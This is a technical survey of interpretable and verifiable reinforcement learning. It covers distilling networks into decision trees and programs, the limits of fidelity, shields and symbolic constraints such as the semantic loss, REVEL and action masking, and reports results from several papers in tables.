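A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the gap below 12 metres?", until it reaches a leaf that names an action. Such trees are hard to train by trial and error. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) reports that an existing method failed even on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole. The paper's algorithm, VIPER, instead trains the tree on the choices of a network that already performs well.

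The simplest way to do this would be to record the network at work and fit a tree to its decisions. But the tree makes small mistakes, which lead it into states that the network never visited and for which it has no examples. An older algorithm, DAgger, solves this problem by running the tree and labelling the states it reaches with the actions the network would have chosen there. VIPER builds on DAgger:

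1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states. The network is the current policy in the first round, and the latest tree is in every later round.
2. Label each state with the network's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Train a new tree on this set with a standard algorithm.
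5. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

The weight of a state *s* is

*w*(*s*) = V(*s*) − min Q(*s*, *a*), with the minimum over all actions *a*.

Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward expected if the agent takes action *a* now and follows the network afterwards, and V(*s*) is the total expected if it follows the network from the start. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action instead of following the network. Suppose that on an open road the best action is worth 20 points and the worst 19, so the weight is 1. For the vehicle six cells from the wall at speed 2, the best action may also be worth 20, but accelerating leads to a crash worth −100. The weight is then 120, so each visit to this state is 120 times as likely to enter the training set as a visit to the open road.

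Bastani and colleagues give an example in which counting every mistake equally leads to choosing the wrong copy. An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. A door near the left end leads to a large reward, the right end gives a slightly smaller one, and the left end gives none. The network walks left and takes the door. The count favors a copy that walks left but misses the door, since it disagrees with the network in only one state, but this copy gets no reward. A copy that always walks right gets nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the network almost everywhere.

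The VIPER paper also proves a bound on how much reward a weighted copy can lose, but the proof assumes a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have. VIPER is therefore a heuristic. It still produced much smaller trees than DAgger, using 769 nodes to play the Atari game Pong perfectly, while DAgger needed 7,967. Even smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

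### Proofs about games and a balancing pole

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Property proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | The paddle never misses the ball (after a repair) | Under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | The pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, standing still | 3 | The system returns to balance from nearby states | 3.9 seconds |
| Atari Pong | 769 | Same move when the state varies slightly, at five states | Under 3 seconds per state |
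| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | None | – |

The proof for toy Pong is the strongest because it covers unlimited time. A ball bounces between three walls and a paddle, and the agent loses if the paddle misses. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If so, it follows by induction that the agent never loses. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and each leaf of the tree specifies a fixed action, so all 40 steps can be written as one formula of linear inequalities, which the solver Z3 can check.

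The tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The researchers examined this case, found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and corrected that action by adding one question at the top of the tree. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem.

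The other proofs cover less. The ten-step proof for cart-pole uses a linear approximation of the physics and starts with the pole almost upright. For the stability proof, Bastani and colleagues had to use a conventional control algorithm as the teacher, because neither the network nor its tree was stable. The resulting tree is therefore not a copy of a network. For Atari Pong, they had no model of how the game behaves, so they could not prove that the agent wins.

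Trees are easier to verify than networks because they have fewer cases to check. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, each of which assigns one action to a box of states, whereas a network with *n* ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases. When Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex on a network for Atari Pong, it took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states tested and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Network verifiers have improved greatly since then, so the speed gap is probably smaller now, at least for properties of single decisions.

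### Policies written as short programs

A simple decision tree compares one reading at a time with a fixed number, but a program can also add up recent readings or repeat an action. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. They first trained a network to drive, then repeatedly altered a program to bring its outputs closer to the network's. As in DAgger, they ran the program itself to find new situations in which to match its outputs to the network's.

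The space of possible programs is huge, so engineers supply a sketch that limits the form a program can take. For TORCS, the sketch allowed programs that switch between PID controllers, standard formulas based on an error, its recent sum and its rate of change. Without the sketch, the search found no program within its 12-hour limit that could finish a race. Without the network, the search found only a slow program for the easier track and none for the harder one.

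The car has 29 sensors, but the acceleration program uses only two. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is within 0.001 units of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. This simplicity made the car slower, with laps averaging 61.6 seconds on the easier track and 159 seconds on the harder one, compared with 54.3 and 110 for the network. However, the programs finished races on four tracks not used in training, while the networks crashed on all four. Training the networks differently might have narrowed this difference.

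Verma and colleagues proved that if the last few engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved limits on the commands, but the simulator already enforces tighter ones. Neither result shows that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a model of the car and the track.

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi et al., 2021) produced programs for Karel, a simple robot that moves around a grid and handles markers. The programs succeeded at climbing stairs and finding the way through a maze. In another task, the robot had to top up every marker in a row. The rows contained three markers on average, and the program repeated the action three times. Anyone who reads this program can predict that it will fail on a row of four. In a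 harvesting task that required nested loops, the method produced a list of actions without any loop.

### Whether a proof about the copy applies to the network

Fidelity is the share of decisions on which a copy and its network agree. Even when fidelity is high, a proof about the copy may not hold for the network. Suppose the fidelity is 99.9% per decision and a journey involves 1,000 decisions. If disagreements are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

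The network takes the same actions as the copy, and is just as safe, until their first disagreement. After that, a proof of the copy's safety no longer applies to the network. If engineers proved that the copy is always safe, they could therefore conclude only that the network's risk on such a journey is at most 63%. To lower this limit to 1%, they would need a fidelity of about 99.999%. Confirming that fidelity with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent test decisions with no disagreements.

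Real disagreements between the copy and the network are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster, fewer journeys contain any, but the clusters may lie in the rare situations that matter most. Measured fidelity also depends on which states the engineers test. If they test only ordinary roads, they may miss that the copy differs from the network in an emergency.

Faults don't transfer reliably either. In toy Pong, the counterexample that Z3 found for the tree was not a fault in the network, and Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had other faults. Verifying the 31-node tree therefore established nothing certain about the 600-neuron network.

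A proof about the copy would also hold for the network if a verifier showed that the two choose the same action in every relevant state. Damour and colleagues did something similar when they compared the ACAS Xu networks with their table box by box. But a verifier that can compare the network with a copy in all those states can often check the property on the network directly, so the proof would not need the copy.

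If engineers install the copy in place of the network, what they verify about the copy no longer has to transfer to the network. Fidelity then matters little, but they need to know how well the copy performs. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) found that a copy with higher fidelity can perform worse. They made two copies of a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree agreed with the network on 78% of states but earned only 46% of its reward. A logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs, agreed on 73% and earned 198%. The regression was therefore the better replacement for this rather weak network. It was a doubtful explanation of the network, though, because a copy that performs twice as well is clearly doing something different.

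### Performance and size on harder tasks

Small trees often match their networks on simple tasks but do so less often on complex ones. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained about 40,000 copies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. The copies almost always matched the original networks on classic control tasks such as cart-pole. On simulated robots and Atari games, they did worse than the networks on average, although trees tended to do better than the other kinds of copy on Atari.

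A tree that keeps most of the network's performance may be too large to read. The half-cheetah tree earned 96% of the network's reward but had 9,757 nodes, too many to review by eye. Larger trees also take longer to verify. The robustness check took under 3 seconds for VIPER's Pong tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree, which was ten times larger.

Kohler and colleagues point out that a person can trace one decision in a tree by following a single path, but has to read the whole tree to check the whole policy. For that check, a compact network may be easier to follow than a very deep tree. They therefore measured both the time a computer needs to choose an action and the size of the whole program. No kind of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

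Another difficulty is that a tree's inputs may themselves come from a neural network, as in Qian and colleagues' work on Atari games. Their decision trees earned about as much reward as the networks in Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. A convolutional network turns each screen image into 16 numbers, and the tree tests, for example, whether number 13 is at most 0.81. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers have no explicit meaning. A proof about such a tree would also not cover the convolutional network that produces its inputs. Their diagrams show only the top three levels of each tree, but the reported rewards come from the full trees.

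Engineers can try to shrink a copy after extracting it. Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify a tree step by step, rerun it after each change, and keep the change only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not become unacceptably worse. This protects the average reward, but a change can break a safety property without lowering that average, so engineers would have to verify the final tree.

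### Distilled rules in a mobile network

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested distilled rules on real equipment. Its system, DeRAN, is for Open RAN, a mobile network design whose open interfaces let operators add their own control programs. DeRAN replaces a trained neural network with rules in each of two such programs. One divides radio capacity among three types of service, and the other decides when a phone should switch to a neighbouring cell.

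DeRAN first reduces the raw measurements to a few concepts that operators already use, such as "channel quality" or "load of the target cell". Experts name each concept and choose the measurements it may depend on. A small neural network then computes its value, between 0 and 1. For the capacity task, a search program looks for formulas that reproduce the original network's outputs. The formula for services that need short delays is

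score = 1.74*s* + 1.26*s*² + 0.62*sl* − 0.74*q*,

where *s* is the stress on these services, *l* the load and *q* the channel quality. An operator can see that the score rises faster and faster as stress increases. For the switching task, DeRAN learns IF-THEN rules. The first one tells the phone to switch if the other cell's signal quality is higher by more than 0.12 and its load is below 0.47.

The formulas may propose actions that are impossible or risky, so DeRAN corrects them in two stages. First, fixed rules handle clear violations, for example by scaling down the shares if they add up to more than the available capacity. Then a small neural network estimates the risk of missing a service target. If the risk is too high, DeRAN repeats a past action that met the targets in the most similar recorded situation.

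Lu and colleagues tested the system indoors on a 5G network with 14 smartphones, in five runs of 10,000 decisions per task. The rules achieved 78% of the original neural network's reward for dividing capacity and 87% for switching cells. They were also faster, with 99% of capacity decisions taking at most 0.27 milliseconds, compared with 3.8 milliseconds for the neural network. The researchers also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed to the capacity task.

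| Version | Reward relative to the original network | Throughput targets missed | Delay targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 100% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| DeRAN | 78% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| DeRAN without the fixed correction rules | 76% | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| DeRAN without the repetition of past actions | 75% | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| DeRAN without either correction | 62% | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| DeRAN with a small network instead of formulas | 87% | 2.9% | 1.8% |

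The formulas alone missed far more targets than the original network, but with the corrections they missed fewer. The original network had no corrections, so this comparison doesn't show that formulas are safer than a network. With the same corrections, the network might have missed even fewer targets and kept more of its reward.

In the last row, the readable formulas earn about nine percentage points less reward on this task, but they shrink the policy from 3,217 symbols to 56. For switching cells, rules with 26 symbols did as well as a small network. Much of the benefit came from the concepts. When Lu and colleagues searched for formulas over the raw measurements instead, the reward dropped to 58% and the formulas became longer.

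DeRAN is easier to inspect than the original network, but Lu and colleagues do not prove that it meets its service targets. Neural networks still compute the concept values and estimate the risk, and an action that worked in a similar situation may fail in the present one. The design also allows the original network to keep learning and the rules to be updated to match. The rules stayed fixed in the tests, but an operator who used this feature would have to review them after each update.

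### Decision trees that explain a shield

Symbolic policies can be unreadable too. Algorithms that synthesise shields usually store them as tables of the actions permitted in each state, without the reasons why those actions are permitted. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn these tables into decision trees. A single tree for the whole shield tends to be large, because a shield may permit any combination of actions, so they split the explanation into three levels.

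The top tree sorts states into four categories. In a safe state, every action has an acceptable risk. In a critical state, only some actions do. In a dangerous state, no action does, although nothing has gone wrong yet. In an unsafe state, the system has already broken the specification. A second tree explains which actions the shield permits in one group of critical or dangerous states. If a user asks why the shield blocks an action, a third tree shows how that action could lead to a violation even if the agent took the safest actions afterwards.

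For the vehicle approaching the wall at speed 2, the top tree would classify distances of 7 or more as safe, 2 to 6 as critical, and 1 as dangerous. The second tree would show that in the critical states the vehicle may always brake, may keep its speed only at a distance of 4 or more, and may never accelerate. If a user asked why it may not accelerate at a distance of 6, the third tree would show that if it did, it would hit the wall even if it then braked fully.

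| Task | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the top tree | Average nodes in a second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two-lane motorway, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three-lane motorway, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Rieder and colleagues require the top tree to classify every state correctly, so it does not have the fidelity problem of a copied network. For the three-lane motorway, most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a single tree. The three levels then reduce the number of nodes a user has to read for one question from 555 to about 100. Some trees are larger than average, such as one second-level tree for the two-lane motorway with variable speed, which had 81 nodes.

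Keeping the trees small also depends on choosing good questions. The researchers wrote many of these by hand, such as whether the car has enough room to brake behind the vehicle in front. For the three-lane motorway, they found that one more question, covering some special cases of changing lanes, would shrink the top tree drastically. Harder tasks also produce larger trees. In a simulation of a frozen lake, the trees stayed small when holes covered about 4% of the surface, but grew with the size of the lake when holes covered 20%. The trees explain only which actions the shield blocks, not why the network chooses one permitted action over another.

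### Whether readable rules help people find faults

Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable their explanations are by counting nodes, and leave a user study for future work. Lu and colleagues count symbols. These counts are easy to compare, but readers can still overlook an error in a short rule. Verma and colleagues write that experiments cannot easily demonstrate interpretability.

Kohler and colleagues cite several user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models based on equations. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose in four situations, and recorded their accuracy, their response times and how much they trusted the tree. The questions used feature values in the thousands, while the published tree works with values below about 20, so the participants may have used a different version. People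 can also follow a tree correctly without noticing that it gives a bad answer, and high trust could be harmful if the tree has a fault.

The repair of the toy Pong tree is better evidence, because the researchers used the tree's structure to find and correct a bad decision. But Z3 had already found the failure, the tree had only 31 nodes, and the researchers had built it themselves.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a more direct way to test whether explanations reveal faults. The researchers built a simulated driver that behaves normally until a particular condition arises, such as the car being in a certain lane, and then tries to hit other cars. Participants had to work out what triggers the change. One group could describe a behaviour and search for video clips of it, while the other watched a fixed selection. Neither group received rules,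 so the study doesn't show whether rules would have helped.

The same test could compare people who have a distilled tree with people who have only videos. However, the tree might not contain the fault. VIPER learns from the states that the network and its copies visit during training. If the trigger never occurs in those states, VIPER has no examples of the dangerous behaviour, and even someone who reads the tree carefully would find only normal driving.

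## Experiments on training networks under symbolic constraints

Engineers can bring symbolic rules into training so that the network learns to follow them, whereas extracting a rule-based copy leaves the original network unchanged. With a soft constraint, the training procedure adds a penalty for breaking a rule, but the finished network may still break it. With a hard constraint, a shield or an extra layer corrects every output that would break the rule. *HardNet* (2024) contrasts a built-in layer, which makes the network satisfy the constraints throughout training, with network verification, which checks them after training.

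### The semantic loss

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add a term for the rules:

total loss = ordinary loss + *w* × semantic loss,

where *w* sets how much the rules count. To compute the new term, they treat the network's output for each label as the probability that the label is true, independently of the others. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the resulting set of labels satisfies the rule:

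L(rule, *p*) = −log Σ Π *p*ᵢ Π (1 − *p*ⱼ).

The sum covers every combination of labels that satisfies the rule. Within each combination, *i* runs over the true labels and *j* over the false ones.

Suppose a network gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.3, and the rule is that exactly one is true. "Red only" has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and "green only" has 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.66, and the loss is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If training moves the outputs to 0.99 and 0.01, the loss falls to 0.02. It would be just as low at 0.01 and 0.99, because the rule doesn't determine which light is on.

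Xu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, this is the only function that meets a list of reasonable conditions. Logically equivalent ways of writing a rule therefore always give the same loss. The sum is quick to compute for "exactly one", but for complicated rules it can have too many terms, and engineers then need automated reasoning tools to evaluate it.

Since the semantic loss doesn't need labels, it can also use unlabelled examples. Xu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. With only 100 labelled images, the rule "exactly one digit" raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With all the images labelled, accuracy rose only from 99.34% to 99.36%. On pictures of clothing, the rule raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7% with 100 labels but did not improve it when all the images were labelled. Most of the benefit for digits probably came from pushing the network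 towards confident answers, since an older penalty on uncertainty, which uses no logic, reached 96.3%. However, there is no obvious way to extend that penalty to more complicated rules, while the semantic loss applies to any rule in propositional logic.

### How often road-scene detectors break the rules

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds 243 rules to a set of 22 driving videos. People had drawn boxes around the road users and traffic lights in these videos and given each box some of 41 labels, such as "pedestrian", "turn left" or "pavement". Of the rules, 214 each name two labels that cannot apply to the same box. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the examples that a motorbike cannot be a bus and that a traffic light cannot turn left. Other rules link actions to road users. For example, anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian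 or a cyclist.

The researchers kept only rules that held for every box in the data. They excluded "pedestrians cross at crossings" because real pedestrians sometimes cross elsewhere, and "nothing moves towards and away from the car at once" because some mistaken labels contradicted it. The remaining rules allow only about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

Six detectors trained without the rules broke at least one of them in more than 90% of their predictions. All six sometimes reported a traffic light as both red and green. The 90% figure probably includes many missing labels as well as contradictory ones, because most predictions broke about two rules, and a prediction without any labels breaks exactly two. One of these requires a road user or traffic light, and the other requires a location unless the object is a traffic light.

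For the soft constraint, Giunchiglia and colleagues added a penalty based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If *t*(*r*) is the degree to which rule *r* is true, the penalty is

α Σ (1 − *t*(*r*)), summed over all the rules.

The experiments used three ways of computing *t*, the truth of a rule. If the network outputs 0.9 for "red" and 0.3 for "green", the three methods give the rule "not both" truths of 0.73, 0.7 and 0.8. The last value comes from the Łukasiewicz method, which adds the truth of "not red" (0.1) to that of "not green" (0.7) and caps the sum at 1. If both outputs are 0.5, this method gives a truth of 1 and no penalty, yet a detector that reports every label above 0.4 would report both colours.

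For the hard constraint, they passed each finished prediction to a solver that finds the smallest correction satisfying all the rules. They first measured size by the number of labels changed, then weighted each change by how reliable the detector usually is on that label and how confident it is in this case. If "red" at 0.9 and "green" at 0.3 are both above the reporting threshold and equally reliable, the weighted version drops "green". Finding the smallest correction can in principle take exponential time, but here it took a few milliseconds at most.

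The table averages the results for the six detectors. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Constraint | Average score | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.57 | More than 90% |
| Soft (Łukasiewicz) | 30.25 | No significant reduction |
| Hard, fewest changes | 29.30 | None |
| Hard, weighted changes | 29.64 | None |
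| Soft and hard (weighted) | 30.35 | None |

The soft constraint made the detectors slightly more accurate but hardly reduced violations, while the hard constraint removed every violation with little effect on accuracy. Counting all changes equally lowered every detector's score, so how a layer corrects a prediction matters. The gains are small and may partly come from selection, because the researchers report the best of several settings for each detector.

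Rules can help more when labels are scarce, as they did for the digits. The *2022 Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop Poster* (2022) gives preliminary results for a method that combines the ROAD-R rules with self-training, in which a network learns from its own predictions for unlabelled images. With 10% of the labels, the score rose from 15.1 to 22.0, but with 50% it rose only from 27.1 to 27.9. Some of this gain may come from self-training rather than the rules.

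### Building the rules into the network

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir et al., 2024) provides hard constraints as a ready-made layer. The user lists the rules in a text file, either as "or" statements about labels or as linear inequalities between numbers, such as a requirement that a patient's highest recorded temperature be at least as high as the lowest. The layer follows the network's last layer and changes any output that breaks a rule. Engineers can add it to a finished network that they cannot alter, or include it during training so that the network learns with the corrections in place.

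Stoian and colleagues report three comparisons with the layer included during training. On ROAD-R, the score rose from 0.288 to 0.303 on a scale from 0 to 1 with *CCN+*, which builds rules of any propositional form into the output layer. A score for predicting gene functions rose from 0.225 to 0.241. For artificial tables of medical and other data, a measure of how useful the data are for training rose from 0.430 to 0.458.

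The guarantee covers any input, including pictures unlike those in the training data, but it only makes the labels consistent with one another. A network that outputs only "green" for a red light satisfies the rule against outputting both colours, so the layer cannot detect the mistake.

### Improving a network and its shield together

For networks that control machines, the constraint has to cover what an action leads to. A fixed shield does this, but a cautious one may block much of what the network could safely learn. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, therefore update the shield during training. Their method, REVEL, starts with a simple symbolic policy *g* that engineers have written by hand and proved safe. The proof supplies an invariant φ, a set of states that the system never leaves under *g*. REVEL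 then repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** It trains a network *f* to imitate the symbolic policy.
2. **Update.** It improves the network by reinforcement learning. The system uses the network's action if every state that could follow lies in φ, and otherwise uses the action of *g*.
3. **Project.** It searches for a new symbolic policy that imitates the improved system and is provably safe. This policy and its invariant form the shield for the next round.

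The network can change freely in the second step because the safety proof depends only on *g* and φ. The symbolic policies consist of linear formulas, each for one region of states, so a verifier can check them far more easily than a network. Anderson and colleagues report that leading verifiers could not verify any of their networks within half an hour, so verifying the network in every round would have been impractical. In the third step, REVEL splits a region in two, fits a safe formula to each half, and keeps the split if the result imitates the system better. For example, a cruise controller that began with one cautious braking formula could gain a separate one for large gaps.

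The experiments compared REVEL with two learning algorithms that lack its safety guarantee. DDPG is a standard method for continuous actions, and its reward here included a penalty for safety violations. CPO is designed to keep a separate safety cost below a limit. Both broke the safety rules on eight of the ten benchmarks. REVEL's proof excludes violations, so the table lists only the other two methods' average violations per training run.

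| Benchmark | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | REVEL: minutes training the network | REVEL: minutes updating the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 32 | 89 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 16 | 157 |
| Road, 2D | 113.4 | 70.8 | 17 | 325 |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 16 | 213 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107.4 | 0 | 16 | 425 |
| Obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 72 | 464 |
| Obstacle 2 | 96 | 118.6 | 73 | 361 |
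| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 22 | 2 |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 | 1 |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 73 | 265 |

Renkhoff and colleagues write in their survey that REVEL outperformed DDPG on seven of the ten benchmarks and CPO on four. The original paper by Anderson and colleagues supports the CPO figure but not the DDPG one. They describe REVEL's performance as "competitive with (or even better than)" DDPG's on seven benchmarks and slightly worse on two, and name only car racing as a significant win. Against CPO, REVEL did better on four benchmarks and slightly worse on two.

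The comparison with a fixed shield shows the loop's effect more clearly, since both versions are safe. Updating the shield improved performance on four benchmarks, greatly on two of them. In cruise control, the car with the fixed shield slowed down first as it approached the car ahead. The REVEL car closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing, while the DDPG and CPO cars crashed.

Keeping training safe required a lot of computation. Except on the pendulum and cruise-control tasks, which have simple safety rules, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its time updating the shield. Engineers also had to write a worst-case model of each environment by hand, using straight-line bounds in place of curved functions. The model stays fixed during training, and the safety properties in these experiments cover only a limited period.

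### Learning which moves the rules forbid

REVEL works with measured quantities such as distances and speeds. If the network receives a picture instead, something has to connect the picture to the symbols in the rules. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) trains a second network to make this connection while the agent learns its task.

One task is Sudoku with handwritten digits. The symbols are statements such as "the top left cell contains a 1". One set of rules describes possible boards, on which no cell contains two numbers. Another set gives each move a precondition. For example, the agent may write a 1 in a cell only if its row and column don't already contain a 1. Before training, a program compiles the rules about boards into a logical circuit that gives every impossible board a probability of zero. A neural network looks at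 the picture and sets the probabilities of the remaining boards. It learns only from whether each move broke a rule, without anyone labelling the digits.

At each step, the system takes the most probable board, removes every move whose precondition fails on it, and rescales the probabilities of the others. If the agent gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is forbidden, the new probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

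Han and colleagues compared their method with six others on 16 puzzles, with five runs each. On every puzzle, it had the lowest violation rate (the share of training episodes with at least one forbidden move) and a final reward at least as high as any other method's. The table shows five of the puzzles and two of the competing methods: PPO, a standard learning algorithm that receives no rules, and PLPG, which makes an action less likely the more probable it is that the action breaks a rule.

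| Puzzle | PPO: reward, violations | PLPG: reward, violations | Action masking: reward, violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | −5.2, 100% | −3.3, 18.3% | 2.7, 4.3% |
| Ten queens on a chessboard | −0.6, 100% | −1.6, 98.2% | 1.0, 1.5% |
| Colouring a graph (fourth example) | −2.3, 100% | −2.1, 11.2% | 1.0, 0.2% |
| Handwritten Sudoku, 2 × 2 | 1.2, 60.0% | −0.5, 16.1% | 1.2, 6.1% |
| Handwritten Sudoku, 5 × 5 | −2.2, 100% | −1.4, 53.7% | 0.8, 2.5% |

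A version of PPO with a soft constraint, a penalty for each violation, still broke the rules in at least 99.9% of episodes on 14 of the 16 puzzles. One reason is that the penalty discourages only the move that incurred it. When Han and colleagues trained the penalized agent and the masking agent on a single forbidden move, the penalized agent became less likely to make that move, while the masking agent became less likely to make any of four related moves.

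The masking agent has an advantage partly because it receives the preconditions and PPO doesn't. The puzzles also suit the method because people know their rules completely. A forbidden move is easy to recognise after the agent has made it, and it harms nobody. A robot that had to break rules to learn them could cause harm, and its violations might be harder to recognise.

The mask is a hard constraint on the board that the second network infers, which may differ from the real board. Violations therefore still occurred on every puzzle, most often early in training, before the second network had learned to read the pictures. The circuit can also grow exponentially with the number of statements and rules. The largest handwritten Sudoku has 125 statements and 782 rules. The program compiles the circuit only once, and each later use takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

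### Mining rules from recorded behaviour

All the methods described so far need someone to write the rules. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from recordings of acceptable behaviour, then uses them to shield networks trained without them.

Recordings of good driving contain no examples of what to avoid. The researchers therefore alter each recording to make a bad one, for instance by speeding it up, moving the car closer to the one in front or letting it run a red light. These alterations show that driving faster or closer is worse, but not where the limits lie. A search program, guided by a language model, then looks for a short formula that the original recordings satisfy and the altered ones violate. The formulas are written in signal temporal logic, which expresses conditions on measured quantities over time. It also gives the margin by which a rule is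 satisfied or violated. For example, if a robot must stay at least 0.48 m from people and passes someone at 0.7 m, it satisfies the rule by 0.22 m.

The program used recordings of cars to find rules about stopping at red lights, keeping a distance and limiting speed in each lane. It used recordings of people steering robots along pavements to find 17 conditions that must always hold. One requires a clearance of at least 0.48 m, and another requires at least 0.6 m unless three or more people are nearby.

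The shield predicts five steps ahead for each available action. If the network's action would break the rules and a person or vehicle is close, the shield substitutes the action with the largest margin. Nukapotula and colleagues tested it in simulation on a driving system based on a vision-language model and on two networks for navigating buildings among people. Only the larger of these two networks has a memory of earlier steps.

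| Network | Measure | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Collisions | 14 | 4 |
| Driver | Red lights run | 13 | 3 |
| Driver | Driving score | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| Driver | Routes completed | 32 | 30 |
| Larger building network | Episodes ending in a collision | 38.1% | 18.5% |
| Larger building network | Successful episodes | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Smaller building network | Episodes ending in a collision | 30.1% | 5.2% |
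| Smaller building network | Successful episodes | 32.1% | 32.7% |

The driving results are based on few collisions. The researchers tried six settings for how much weight the shield gives to the network's own preference. Collisions fell from 14 to between four and nine, a reduction of 36% to 71%, with no steady trend across the settings. The building results are firmer because each condition had 1,839 episodes. The shield for the larger network already allows for that network's preferences. A stricter version reduced the network's success rate by 4.3 percentage points, probably because the substituted actions created situations that its memory had not been trained on.

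A shield based on mined rules can be no better than the rules. When Nukapotula and colleagues checked the pavement rules against other simulated recordings, the rules flagged only 52% of 1,696 contacts with people and wrongly flagged 22% of 2,599 periods without contact. The prediction also assumes that people keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. Most of the larger network's remaining collisions involved someone approaching from the side or from behind. The simulator gave the shield people's exact positions, which a real robot would have to estimate. Nukapotula and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the mined constraint, which covers only the kinds of behaviour represented in their alterations and measurements.

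### Learning with a shield and then removing it

Engineers may hope to remove a shield once a network has learned to behave safely under it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six simulated tasks in which the agent can't observe the whole situation. In one of them, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. It observes only whether its current position is a trap or the exit.

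The shield keeps a list of all the states that are consistent with what the agent has done and observed. It permits an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, there is a course of action that avoids every trap and can still reach the goal from every state on the updated list. This requires a model of which moves are possible, but not of their probabilities. Computing each shield took at most a few minutes.

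Shielded agents usually learned faster, mainly because they survived long enough to find the reward. In the maze, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the exit after about 47 with it. The shield helped little in a task where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, because it seldom restricted the agent there. Even with the shield, random actions reached the goal in only 8% of attempts, compared with about 1% without it. Giving the agent the list of possible states but no shield also helped it learn, though less, and it still made unsafe moves.

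To test the effect of removing the shield, Carr and colleagues trained agents with it for 1,000 episodes and then either switched it off at once or applied it with a steadily decreasing probability. The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks. Each episode can have at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
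|---|---|---|
| Without a shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| With a shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

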